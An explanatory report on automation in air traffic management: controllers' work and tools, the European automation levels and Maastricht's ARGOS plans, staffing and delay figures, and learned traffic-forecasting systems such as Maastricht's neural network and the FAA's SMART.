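# Automation in air traffic management: the changing role of the controller and the use of learned systems

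## What air traffic controllers do and what their tools do today

Air traffic management keeps aircraft safely apart and keeps traffic within what airspace and airports can handle. Its central part is air traffic control, in which people on the ground give pilots instructions such as a heading, an altitude, a speed or permission to land. The rest is planning, which sets how many flights may use a piece of airspace in a given hour and where that airspace's boundaries run. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs most of this. Most European countries have their own provider, such as NATS in the United Kingdom, and EUROCONTROL, an organisation of European states, coordinates traffic across borders.

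Controllers use a great deal of software, but it does not make their decisions. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that, as of January 2026, no system in operation made these decisions, despite more than five decades of research on automating them.

### One flight, from schedule to landing

For a morning flight from Brussels to Barcelona, for example, the airline settles its schedule with the two airports months ahead. Some hours before departure it files a flight plan with the route, speed and cruising altitude, and flow managers at EUROCONTROL compare that plan with all the others for the day. If too many flights are due over eastern France at nine o'clock, they give this one a later take-off time and it waits at the gate.

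From there the flight passes from one controller to the next. An aerospace engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing described the American sequence for CNN. In the tower, a ground controller directs the taxiing aircraft and a local controller clears it for take-off, and both rely mostly on looking out of the window. An approach controller then guides the aircraft as it climbs away from the airport. En-route controllers, who work at large map displays, handle the cruise. Near the destination, another approach controller lines the aircraft up with the other arrivals, and a tower controller clears it to land. At each handover the pilot changes to the next controller's radio frequency.

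Controllers also handle unusual problems. The same engineer describes a small aircraft whose cockpit indicators could not confirm that the landing gear was down. The controller had the pilot fly low past the tower, looked at the wheels, called out the fire trucks as a precaution, and guided the aircraft around to land.

### The sector and the two-person team

Providers divide airspace into blocks called sectors, each handled by one controller or a team of two. In the United States, according to the engineer, a sector where controllers sequence landings at a busy airport may cover a few cubic miles, while a quiet en-route sector may cover more than 30,000.

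The usual en-route team has an executive controller and a planner. The executive talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft inside the sector apart. The planner looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors on the transfer point and level (an altitude in hundreds of feet) at which each flight will enter and leave. A good planner removes problems before the executive sees them, for instance by asking the previous sector to deliver a flight 2,000 feet lower. Böhm, Meier and colleagues point out in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that single-controller operation, in which one person does both jobs, exists today only in low traffic, such as at night.

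Every sector has a declared capacity, the number of flights per hour that it can officially accept. This number depends mostly on the controllers' workload, since the sky over eastern France, for example, has room for far more aircraft than two people can follow. When traffic builds up, a supervisor can raise the total by splitting a sector in two and opening a second position, but this takes more staff. A centre short of staff has to keep sectors merged, and a merged sector accepts fewer flights than its parts would separately, which leads to delays. Planners of automation take a close interest in workload because it limits capacity in this way.

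### Losing separation and ensuring it

In en-route airspace, controllers typically keep any two aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet (about 300 m) apart vertically. These distances are called the separation minima, and a conflict is a predicted situation in which two aircraft would come closer than both. Controllers have little time to respond when a prediction is wrong. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots approach each other at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the 5-mile minimum in 20 seconds.

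The NATS training college teaches a stricter standard than the separation minima. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, one aircraft is cruising at 34,000 feet, and the pilot of another, at 31,000 feet on a crossing track, wants to climb to 36,000. The controller estimates that the climbing aircraft will pass through the other's level with eight miles to spare, so clearing it straight to 36,000 feet would probably keep them separated. But the estimate depends on the wind, the aircraft's weight and how promptly the pilot reacts. A controller who ensures separation clears the climb only to 33,000 feet and waits until the tracks have crossed, so that both aircraft are still safe if the radio fails in the meantime.

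The distinction between ensuring separation and merely not losing it matters for judging software. Carvell and colleagues ran two experimental control programs, Hawk and Falcon, through simulated exercises from the NATS basic course and had the college's instructors grade them. Falcon never lost separation, but the assessor marked it unsatisfactory on safety because it had not ensured separation in several situations. Hawk also kept the minima throughout, but the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. Both programs would have scored perfectly on a measure that counted only losses of separation.

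### The tools, from months ahead to the last seconds

*Flow planning* covers the period from months to hours before a flight reaches a sector. Software uses the filed plans to compute when each flight will enter each sector, counts the entries per hour and compares the count with the declared capacity. If it predicts an overload, people can open another sector, reroute some flights or cap the number of entries. Once European flow managers have set a cap, a program allocates take-off times, roughly in the order in which the flights would have reached the sector. Flow planning is therefore already partly automatic, but it does not determine how aircraft stay apart.

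In 2026, the FAA began rolling out a much more ambitious planning tool, the $875 million SMART system, at three airports around Washington. According to WWNO's public-radio report *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, SMART uses all planned airline flights, along with weather and wind, to adjust schedules and reduce congestion. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

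The *conflict probe* looks up to about 20 minutes ahead. It predicts each aircraft's path from the flight plan, the radar position, the forecast wind and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and descends. It then compares the paths in pairs and marks any two aircraft that may come too close. In many systems the controller can also test an instruction, such as a new level, to see whether it would cause another conflict. At cruising speed, an aircraft flies 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes, often more than the width of the sector, so the probe is mainly a planner's tool. It is also frequently wrong about climbing aircraft, because the ground system usually does not know their weight. The controller judges whether a marked conflict is real and decides which aircraft to move, how and when.

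The *short-term alert* covers about the last two minutes. It uses a deliberately cruder method, extending each aircraft's present track and rate of climb in a roughly straight line, and makes the display flash if two aircraft would breach the minima. Because it depends little on the flight plan, it can catch the error when a pilot mishears a level or a controller overlooks a pair of aircraft. It doesn't suggest a remedy, so the controller has to find a turn or level change at once and radio it to the pilot.

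*Collision avoidance in the cockpit* is the last layer and needs no controller. Equipment on board interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their distance and altitude from the replies, and estimates the time to the closest approach. With well under a minute left, it commands the pilot to climb or descend, and the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates so that one goes up and the other down. Pilots follow the command even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. In aviation this command is called a resolution advisory, but researchers working on controllers' tools use the same term for an instruction that ground software proposes to the controller to remove a conflict.

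In the en-route centre, software predicts paths and flags conflicts, and people decide what to do. The engineer writing for CNN mentions American systems that suggest how to sequence arriving aircraft into a smooth flow, so Carvell and colleagues go a little too far when they say that today's tools offer no suggestions. The closest thing to automated decisions they could find was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that was not yet in operation when they wrote.

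### Written rules and learned behaviour

All of these tools could in principle work in either of two ways. One is rule-based software, in which people write down what the program should do. Hawk's developers, for example, interviewed controllers, studied the training material and turned what they learned into a decision tree, with one set of rules for resolving conflicts and another for shortening routes and getting aircraft up to their cruising level. Anyone who wants to know why Hawk turned an aircraft can find the rule, though it may take time. When the instructors criticised Hawk's planning in January 2025, the developers rewrote the logic to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and by August its planning was satisfactory.

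A learned system is software whose behaviour is fitted to data or simulated experience. Developers choose the general form of the program and what counts as success, and a training procedure sets the thousands or millions of numbers inside it. To predict a climb, a rule-based program might apply the equations of flight with an assumed weight, while a learned one would be fitted to many recorded climbs until its predictions came close to what those aircraft did. Learned systems help most where nobody can write the rule down, and controllers find much of their own skill hard to put into words. The disadvantages are that no single line of the program explains a given output, and that performance may drop when the traffic or weather differs from the training data.

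Falcon is neither. For each traffic situation, it searches many possible plans for one that meets goals its developers wrote down. Nothing in it comes from past data. ARGOS also relies on hand-made problem-solving rules. In this field, "AI" covers all of these approaches.

### Why providers want more automation

In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American expert panel argued that controllers are poor at watching for rare and unexpected events, projecting complicated flight paths forward and holding many details in memory, but good at solving unfamiliar problems. The panel wanted automation to make up for the weaknesses while still using the strengths, and it did not accept that a technology should be installed just because it was available. The first weakness is a problem for later plans that have controllers supervise software, because supervisors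 spend more time watching for rare events. These arguments are still current, and the main change since 1998 has been in the pressure from traffic and staffing.

An average of 35,959 flights a day crossed European airspace between June and August 2026, a record and 2.4% more than a year earlier, according to EUROCONTROL figures reported in the German trade press (Fink, 2026, *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*). Flow restrictions affected 21% of these flights. The resulting delay averaged 3.3 minutes across all flights, or about 16 minutes per affected flight. EUROCONTROL attributed 49% of the en-route delay to shortages of capacity and staff at control centres and 43% to thunderstorms. Better tools for controllers could reduce some of the delay caused by shortages, but much less of the delay caused by thunderstorms.

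In the *Performance Review Report 2024*, EUROCONTROL's review commission called Europe's air traffic delays in 2024 the worst for decades, put their cost to airlines at about €2.8 billion and warned that 2025 might be worse. Flow delay instead fell by 17% in 2025, to 2.4 minutes per flight, helped by milder weather and better coordination, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026). En-route delay was still 1.7 minutes per flight, against a European Union target of 0.9. Over the decade from 2015, delays more than doubled while traffic grew modestly, at an estimated cost of €16.1 billion to airlines and passengers, according to AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions*.

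Good figures for the European staff shortage are harder to find. Böhm and colleagues put the gap at roughly 700 controllers, but without a clear date. CANSO, the providers' trade association, reports in *New EU report highlights need for greater investment* that the number of working controllers has risen but that recruiting and training enough of them remains very difficult. Shortages are also local. In one week of June 2026, EUROCONTROL (2026) traced 28% of en-route delay to France, 23% to Spain and 14% to Greece, and named staffing as a cause in all three. In Greece, traffic redirected by the Middle East crisis added to the load. In France, so did the changeover to 4-FLIGHT, a new traffic system, since new software can reduce capacity before it increases it.

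The American case for automation rests more on a shortage of controllers than on traffic, which in fiscal 2025 was still 16% below its 2000 peak. The FAA reported in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* that it had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026 against a target of 12,563. That target is disputed. The FAA previously aimed for 14,633, and the controllers' union prefers a staffing model that calls for more controllers, according to the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact. The shortfall is about 1,560 against the new target and 3,600 against the old one. Overtime rose from 2.4% of hours in 2008 to 7.3% in 2025, at a cost of $259 million, and the FAA considers this level a cause of fatigue and resignations.

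Hiring closes the gap slowly. The FAA took on a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*), but certification takes two to three years and many trainees drop out. The agency expects to lose 743 at its academy in 2026 alone. It plans 6,900 hires over three years but forecasts only about 600 more certified controllers, for a total of 11,312 at the end of 2028, which is still below even the lower target. Transferring experienced controllers is not a quick solution either, because they have to qualify again at the new facility. About 1,000 of those now in training are previously certified controllers doing this.

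According to the FAA, the average controller spends about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. Local managers still draw up the schedules by hand. The agency calculates that raising the time spent on traffic to more than five hours through better scheduling would be enough to meet the staffing target, with no new software for controlling aircraft.

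## How European and American plans would change the controller's job

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), Europe's official response to delays and staff shortages, would move much of the controller's present work to software by 2045. The SESAR Joint Undertaking is the partnership of the European Union, service providers and manufacturers that runs Europe's research on air traffic management, and its plan guides what providers buy and which rules regulators write first. American officials say publicly that software will help with planning and controllers will stay in charge of separation, but the two positions differ less than these statements suggest.

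### What there is to automate

People who disagree about automating air traffic control often have different parts of the job in mind. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can automate each stage to a different degree. The short-term alert, for example, gathers and analyses information on its own but leaves the controller to choose an action and radio it to the pilot. Data link, which sends instructions to the cockpit as text messages, automates only the last stage.

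Two years earlier, the National Research Council had published a ten-step scale for the choosing stage, in the report that Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit. At step 1 the computer offers no help, and at step 4 it suggests one course of action. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at step 6 the human has only a limited time to veto it. At step 7 it acts first and then informs the human, at step 9 it informs the human only if it decides to, and at step 10 it ignores the human altogether. The difference between steps 5 and 7 is easy to miss in a policy document but large at a radar position, because at step 7 the aircraft may already be turning when the controller learns of it.

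The panel treated information separately, because software can shape a decision without making it. A display might grey out aircraft irrelevant to a conflict, or hide them. The controller would still make every decision, but could not take account of hidden aircraft.

### One crossing conflict at each level

The European plan describes five automation levels, from 0 to 4, by what the software does at each of the four stages and how much authority the human keeps. Suppose a flight from Brussels to Barcelona is cruising south over France at 36,000 feet, and a flight from Munich to Bordeaux is approaching from the east at the same altitude. In twelve minutes they will pass three miles apart, two miles less than the separation minimum.

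At *level 0* (low automation), the software collects the radar data and flight plans, predicts both paths and marks the pair. The controller decides what to do, perhaps turning the Brussels flight to pass behind the other, checks that the turn causes no new problems, and gives the instruction. This is roughly how en-route centres work now.

At *level 1*, decision support, the software also shows which solutions would work. It might list three possible instructions, or shade the headings and levels that are free of conflicts. The controller picks one and issues it. The planners call this role the enhanced decision-maker.

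At *level 2*, resolution support, the software proposes the single solution it ranks best, say a ten-degree right turn for the Brussels flight. The controller, now a "director", accepts it or substitutes another. The software then sends the instruction "when due and if safe". Some minutes may pass between the approval and the turn, so the controller relies on the software to detect any change in the traffic.

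At *level 3*, conditional automation, the software chooses the turn and sends it without asking. The controller becomes a supervisor who decides which aircraft to hand to the software, watches what it does with them, and overrides decisions that look wrong. The plan's example of a reason to override is that the controller understands something about the operation that the software does not. A neighbouring centre might have told the controller that the airspace to the right is about to close. The definition does not specify whether the controller sees the turn before or after the pilot does, which is the difference between steps 6 and 7 on the American scale.

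At *level 4*, confined automation, the software detects and solves conflicts "silently" within its operating scope, the set of conditions in which it may act, so the controller may never learn that there was a conflict. If thunderstorms push the traffic outside that scope, the software prompts the controller to supervise it. If the controller intervenes for any reason, the system drops back to level 3. The planners call the controller in this role a safeguarder. Level 4 is close to step 9 on the American scale.

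| Level | Controller's role | Human authority | EASA AI level | European milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Makes and carries out all decisions | Full | 1A | By 2030 |
| 1, decision support | Enhanced decision-maker | Full | 1B | None of its own |
| 2, resolution support | Director | Full | 2A | By 2035 |
| 3, conditional automation | Supervisor | Partial | 2B | None of its own |
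| 4, confined automation | Safeguarder | Limited | 3A | By 2045, for certain phases of flight |

The fourth column refers to the six AI levels of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in the EU. The levels reflect how much authority the human keeps. At 1A the system supplies or analyses information, and at 1B it helps the human choose. At 2A it acts at the human's direction, at 2B it acts under supervision, and at 3A it acts alone while the human stands by as a safeguard. At 3B nobody oversees it. The planners matched their own scale to the first five levels and left out 3B, so even the plan for 2045 keeps a person who can step in. The match applies only to functions that use AI. A level 4 function written entirely in ordinary code would have no EASA AI level, which matters for how regulators approve it.

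### The dates, and how they have moved

According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, air traffic management across Europe will operate at level 0 by 2030, with learned systems gradually entering supporting jobs such as flow planning. Most of the software that level 0 requires is already in place, so the work up to 2030 is mainly to finish installing it. Europe is to reach level 2 by 2035 and level 4 "for certain phases of flight" by 2045, falling back to lower levels whenever a situation lies outside the operating scope. The roadmap does not specify which phases.

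Several of the tools it lists for 2035 do not by themselves amount to level 2. Speech recognition turns the controller's spoken instructions into data that the system can use, and attention guidance directs the controller to the part of the display that needs attention. Both belong to the information stages. Conflict software good enough for controllers to accept its proposals, together with a data link that can carry multi-part instructions, would raise a centre to level 2.

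The plan for that decade also includes a staffing change that doesn't need such software. In some airspace, one planner would work with two executive controllers, so two sectors would need three people instead of four.

Controllers today give most instructions by radio. En-route controllers can send simple ones by data link, but the pilot cannot load them directly into the aircraft's systems. By the 2045 milestone, ground and aircraft systems are to exchange most routine instructions directly, and voice will no longer be the main channel. Some information will be lost with the radio calls, because pilots on a shared frequency overhear what the controller tells other aircraft, and a controller can hear the hesitation of a pilot who has not understood.

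Earlier editions had earlier end dates. According to the history in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan*, the 2012 update aimed at full deployment of the SESAR concept by 2030 and the 2015 update looked to 2035. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2019) scheduled its final phase for completion by 2040, and the current edition schedules it for completion by 2045. The end point has therefore stayed about twenty years away, partly because the goal has grown. The 2019 edition added drones, and the 2025 edition added hydrogen and electric aircraft and flights at very high altitude.

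Interim targets are harder to follow. The 2019 edition gave each phase an automation level from 0 to 5, on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. The 2025 edition replaced that scale with the present one, which stops at 4 and has no step called full automation, so the old interim levels cannot be compared directly with the new ones.

How much has been installed is a better test. Both editions divide the work into four phases, A to D. The SESAR Joint Undertaking found that providers were rolling out 83% of the available solutions for phase A, which was due for completion in 2025, and 61% for phase B, due in 2030. For phase C, which should bring Europe to level 2 by 2035, the figure was 8%. Of the remaining phase C solutions, 79% of the total were still with the bodies that write standards and regulations, and nobody had taken up the other 13%.

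Past projects have also taken longer than the programme's schedule allows. A new idea has taken at least seven to ten years to reach the point where providers could install it, and installation has taken at least ten to fifteen more. At that pace, work begun in 2025 would finish between 2042 and 2050. To meet its date, the programme needs to cut development to five years on average and installation to ten at most, but the planners concede that digital projects have lately taken longer to develop. One package of improvements that EU law makes compulsory, now called Common Project One, began as a proposal in 2013 and has its last deadline in December 2027.

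### Where the planners expect to need AI

The roadmap distinguishes automation from AI. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says software can reach high levels of automation without AI for simple tasks and situations, but expects complex tasks to need it. A program can use written rules to solve the geometry of two cruising aircraft crossing with nothing else nearby. The same crossing among a dozen climbing and descending aircraft, with a storm to the south, has too many combinations for a short list of rules.

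A task described as "needing AI" does not necessarily need a learned system. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's vision for 2045, learned systems work alongside conventional calculation to predict aircraft paths, including the predictions used by the tools that find and resolve conflicts. To support complex decisions, the vision uses "symbolic rule-based AI", meaning programs that reason with rules written by people. The planners thus put learning mostly where data are plentiful and errors show up quickly, since every flight reveals whether its predicted path was right. For help with choosing instructions, they rely on rules that engineers can read. Many research groups have instead trained systems to choose the instructions themselves.

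In 2025 centres used machine learning only marginally, in processes that were not critical to safety, such as landside airport tasks and path predictions that supplement the ordinary traffic forecast.

### Maastricht's way around the supervisor

EUROCONTROL's control centre at Maastricht handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Its strategy is based on a dislike of making controllers supervisors of software. In the slides *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, who heads the development of traffic management systems at the centre, sets out three stages of automation. In the human-centred stage, tools speed up decisions that people make. In the next stage, which the slides call technology-centred, software makes most of the decisions and operators monitor it. In the full automation stage, the system runs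 itself with a few engineers present.

A centre can increase automation in two ways. On "Path A" it automates more and more functions across all its airspace, and its controllers eventually become monitors. On "Path B" it automates completely in a restricted setting first, then enlarges that setting step by step. The slides compare this with self-driving cars. A carmaker can add driver assistance everywhere until the driver only has to watch, or it can run driverless cars on a few well-mapped streets and then add more streets.

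The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre chose Path B. Its strategy presentation sets three objectives: full automation of the planning just before a flight arrives, software that decides on instructions and helps carry them out in complex traffic, and fully automatic separation in basic traffic. Controllers would still handle complex traffic, with strong support, but would no longer handle most routine flights. The centre is working towards this with its ARGOS prototype, which EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents as the vision for the next-generation control system.

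In the Master Plan's terms, Maastricht wants level 4 for some flights early, without first spending years at level 3 for all of them. The European milestones also jump from level 2 to level 4. But level 4, as the planners define it, falls back to level 3 whenever something goes wrong, so controllers would still have to act as supervisors at those times. Path B also needs a dependable way of telling basic flights from complex ones. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a study from Delft University of Technology, calls this a key challenge for such a system and notes that there are few practical examples of humans and software sharing traffic.

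Hendrickx argues to controllers that automation would improve their work by giving them less routine, less stress even with more traffic, and more time to train in the simulator. Hendrickx's slides also cite the pandemic as a reason to let go of routine, because controllers were bored at near-empty sectors and the centre used high-intensity training to keep them competent. The same experience can also be a warning, since controllers whose routine flights have gone to the software may need extra training to stay in practice.

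Legal responsibility would also move. According to a study of liability for ARGOS, people would probably bring claims against the organisation and the manufacturer rather than the individual operator, and courts would ask whether the product was defective rather than whether somebody was negligent. That seems fair to a controller who no longer chooses the instruction.

### What providers and American officials promise

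CANSO, whose European branch represents 36 organisations, has published its own vision for 2035, which supports carrying out the Master Plan but is much vaguer about the controller's role. It says technology and AI will "support human-decision making" by predicting traffic more accurately and detecting conflicts faster, which covers only the gathering and analysis stages of the four. The vision sets no automation levels and does not mention software that proposes or sends instructions, though the Master Plan includes both by 2035. It is more concrete about staff. CANSO wants providers to involve them early in design and wants a licence based on general competence, which it expects to shorten controllers' training.

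In an April 2026 interview for CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, rejected the idea that AI might manage the airspace in place of a controller. QOSHE's *Duffy* (2026), another account of the interview, quotes him as leaving "the final say, in anything we do" to a controller. The software he had in mind would compare airline schedules up to 45 days ahead and move some flights by five or ten minutes.

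Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company building the SMART planning system, says the project "is not about automating air traffic control" and that a human traffic manager makes every decision (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). A participant in the FAA's wider AI project said the project did not focus on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026).

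These statements are credible as a description of what the FAA is buying now, because adjusting schedules weeks ahead does not involve keeping aircraft apart. They are less useful for predicting the controller's future job. Controllers can keep the final say even when much of their work is automated. At European level 2, the human has the final say, but the software works out every instruction and sends it. The European planners do not propose to remove controllers either, but their roadmap gives no figure for how many Europe would need in 2045. A promise not to replace controllers does not determine how many aircraft each of them will handle.

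The controllers' union has been cautious for a different reason. It told WWNO that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, so it could not judge how the system would affect its members. Its lack of involvement matters less than it would for a tool that handles conflicts between aircraft, because SMART's direct users are traffic managers. It is still an awkward start, since American experts recommended in 1998 that controllers be involved in such work.

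### The case for human-centred automation

The National Research Council called its recommendation human-centred automation. Besides matching automation to people's strengths and weaknesses, designers should work with users and human-factors specialists from the start, and test each tool in properly designed simulation experiments with real controllers. Providers should then introduce the tool gradually, with training, and monitor its first months of operation closely enough to correct mistakes. Few people in the field would object to this, and both the European roadmap and the CANSO vision also recommend early involvement.

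The panel's more demanding point was that the level of automation should depend on the uncertainty and risk of the task. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is low-risk and predictable, so software can do it alone. An instruction to an aircraft is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may carry it out wrongly. Where uncertainty and risk are high, the panel wanted only low levels of automation for choosing actions. Read strictly, this rules out levels 3 and 4 for separating aircraft, since every solution to a conflict requires an instruction to an aircraft.

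Technology has weakened part of this objection. In the Maastricht design that Hendrickx describes, the ground system sends a new level by data link, then reads the level the crew has selected from the aircraft's own transmissions. For a turn, it compares the route it sent with the path planned by the aircraft's computer. If a pilot misread an altitude, the error would show up before the aircraft reached the wrong level. These checks do not help when the pilot understands the instruction but cannot comply, for instance because of a thunderstorm on the new heading.

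Defenders of level 4 can also argue that limiting the software to an operating scope follows the panel's rule. If the software acts alone only in calm weather and simple traffic, it acts only where uncertainty is low. This argument works in principle, but it depends on how reliably the system detects when conditions are moving outside its scope.

### What the plans ask of a supervisor

The planners support their case mainly with projections. They forecast that traffic will grow about 5% a year until 2030, though it rose only 2.4% in the summer of 2026. They expect every euro the industry invests to return 17 by 2050. They also expect Phases A to C to raise en-route capacity by 59.7% over 2012, a very precise figure given that most of the systems are not yet running. In its roadmap, the SESAR Joint Undertaking cites no trial to support its claim that software will handle situations "as well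 as or better than when the human is involved". It instead describes a method of testing each system with its users, measuring human performance, and looking for early signs of decline.

A supervising controller needs to know things the software doesn't, or there would be no reason to override it. Much of that knowledge is local, such as how traffic behaves over a particular border or what a neighbouring centre tends to do on busy mornings. The roadmap would have controllers cover wider areas, with licences based on skill in operating the system rather than on particular sectors. This would make staffing far more flexible, but it would also reduce the local knowledge that controllers need to supervise the software.

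The definition of level 4 and the description of the safeguarder's role differ on when the human is involved. Under the definition, the software calls on the human only when it reaches the limit of its scope. The safeguarder then takes over traffic that the software has been arranging and has to build up situation awareness while the conflict approaches. The roadmap sets no minimum warning time for this handover. Under the role description, the software works "under the supervision of the human" throughout, so the safeguarder spends the shift watching for rare events, which the National Research Council listed among the things that controllers do badly.

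The software also has to detect that the moment has come, which is hard to guarantee. The 1998 panel gave the example of a construction worker with a backhoe who once cut the power to the centre that controls approaches to New York, an event that no analyst was likely to have listed in advance.

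## Learned prediction in traffic-flow planning

Flow planning depends on an accurate forecast of how many flights will reach each sector and airport in each hour. The control centre at Maastricht has used a learned system to improve its forecast since 2018. SMART, which the FAA began using in September 2026, forecasts traffic and also proposes new routes and departure times.

### A sector for 40 flights and a forecast of 48

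For example, a sector may have a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour. Early in the morning, the software uses the flight plans to count 48 flights due to enter between nine and ten o'clock and 30 in the next hour.

If two more controllers are on shift, the simplest remedy is to split the sector. Otherwise the flow manager can cap entries at 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds. If the 48 flights are evenly spread, one is due every 75 seconds, so each is delayed 15 seconds more than the one before it, and the last enters almost 12 minutes late. The queue shrinks during the quieter hour and clears at 10:48. By then 71 flights have been delayed by a total of 432 minutes, and most of them waited at the gate.

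Rerouting may cause less delay. If eight flights each take four extra minutes to go around the sector, the total is 32 minutes. But the neighbouring sectors need room for them, and a neighbour that expects 35 flights and can accept 40 has room for only five. Wanke, Taber and colleagues note in *Human-In-The-Loop Evaluation of a Multi-Strategy Traffic Management Decision Support Capability* that such measures interact in ways that are hard to predict. With enough notice, airlines could also move eight flights into the ten o'clock hour, which would then have 38, and passengers would see a slightly different timetable.

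This assumes the forecast of 48 is right. If only 40 flights were going to enter the sector, the cap caused seven hours of unnecessary delay. If the forecast was 40 and 48 flights enter, nobody has capped the flow, and two controllers have to handle 20% more traffic than the sector's official capacity.

### Correcting the flight plan at Maastricht

Flight plans are an unreliable basis for this count because aircraft often leave the filed route when controllers give shortcuts or military areas open and close. Belkoura (2021), in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*, described a neural network that the Maastricht centre uses to correct for this. It predicts an aircraft's actual path up to six hours before the aircraft reaches Maastricht's airspace, using the filed plan, the schedule of military areas and fixed facts such as the departure and destination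 airports. Its engineers trained it on the paths of past flights, and gave it coordinates instead of waypoint names so that it would keep working when a waypoint was renamed.

The centre first used the network on one traffic flow and added four more in December 2019, after controllers had checked its output. By June 2021 the network covered 10 to 15% of the centre's traffic. Belkoura's slides chart the percentage improvement in the horizontal path over the filed plan for the south-west flow through 2020. The chart's scale runs to 40%, but the slides give no average, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

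A more accurate predicted path does not always give a more accurate count of the flights in a sector. The path may clip the corner of a sector that the aircraft never enters, or enters so briefly that the neighbouring controller keeps it. The Maastricht engineers therefore built a second network to predict which sectors a flight will skip because of controllers' working habits. In the example above, if eight of the 48 flights only cut a corner and the neighbouring controller keeps them, the sector has 40 flights and needs no cap.

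This second network can wrongly predict that flights will skip the sector, which removes them from the count and gives controllers more traffic than planned. It can also fail to predict a skip, which makes the count too high and may cause needless delay. Belkoura considers the first error worse, and the engineers would rather have the second, but flow managers stop believing the tool if it misses too many skips.

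Forecasting is harder in the days before airlines file their plans, because the planner also has to guess the route. *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction*, the final report of a doctoral project, compared a learned forecast with PREDICT, the tool Europe's flow managers use at this stage. The learned forecast used models fitted to the habits of individual airlines and predicted 89.6% of routes correctly, against 82.8% for PREDICT. It was a research result, whereas the Maastricht network was already part of daily operations.

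### What SMART takes in and what it proposes

SMART draws on about 200 data streams. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet, lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and operational constraints among them. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they also include controller staffing and air traffic control communications. From these the software predicts where traffic will exceed capacity, then recommends routes and departure times that would avoid the problem. It updates both as the day goes on. It uses predictive machine learning and not the generative kind behind chatbots, as Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

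The contractor is Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold similar software, Flyways AI, to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), its announcement of 22 June, the FAA described two products under one 12-year contract. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will be the new data system for the national command centre that manages traffic flows. SMART is an addition to FMDS, and the FAA chose to try SMART with airlines while FMDS was still in development.

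The FAA introduced SMART quickly. Six days before the contract award, an FAA official said that key details of what the software would do still needed to be defined, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The official also promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Limited operations began on 21 September around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, and the FAA planned a 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after operations began, it extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres.

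### Who decides what

According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the software's output and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers then separate the traffic that reaches them as usual.

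A traffic manager might decide that a flight from Tampa will take a more southerly route to Dallas because the usual one is busy. A controller on that route decides whether the flight must stop its climb at 33,000 feet to stay clear of another aircraft. SMART applies to the traffic manager's decision, and it changes the controller's work only by changing how many aircraft arrive, when, and from which direction.

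Officials have blurred the distinction between planning traffic flow and separating aircraft. In April, Transportation Secretary Duffy described software that would notify a controller to change a flight path slightly, up to two hours before a conflict, according to Travel Tomorrow. That sounds like an early conflict probe for the controller separating the aircraft. The FAA also writes that SMART finds "potential conflicts", but in its fact sheet "conflicts" mostly means competing plans for the same airspace or runway, not two aircraft about to pass too close. These descriptions help explain why many people thought AI was going to direct aircraft.

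### The results so far

The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is about 30 hours of flying time in total, with fewer than four flights rerouted a day. The figures may well be accurate, but they cover only flights whose reroutes went ahead and don't show how many recommendations people rejected, how often the forecasts were right, or whether delays fell for other flights.

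Officials have described only one flight in any detail, a cargo aircraft flying from Tampa to Dallas-Fort Worth. In AviationPros' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*, the transportation department says that the flight was due when demand exceeded the airport's capacity. SMART recommended a shorter route to the south, and the aircraft landed 12 minutes early. The department gave neither the date nor the operator. A shorter route saves fuel, but it relieves a crowded airport only if the aircraft lands before the rush, and the account does not make clear whether this one did.

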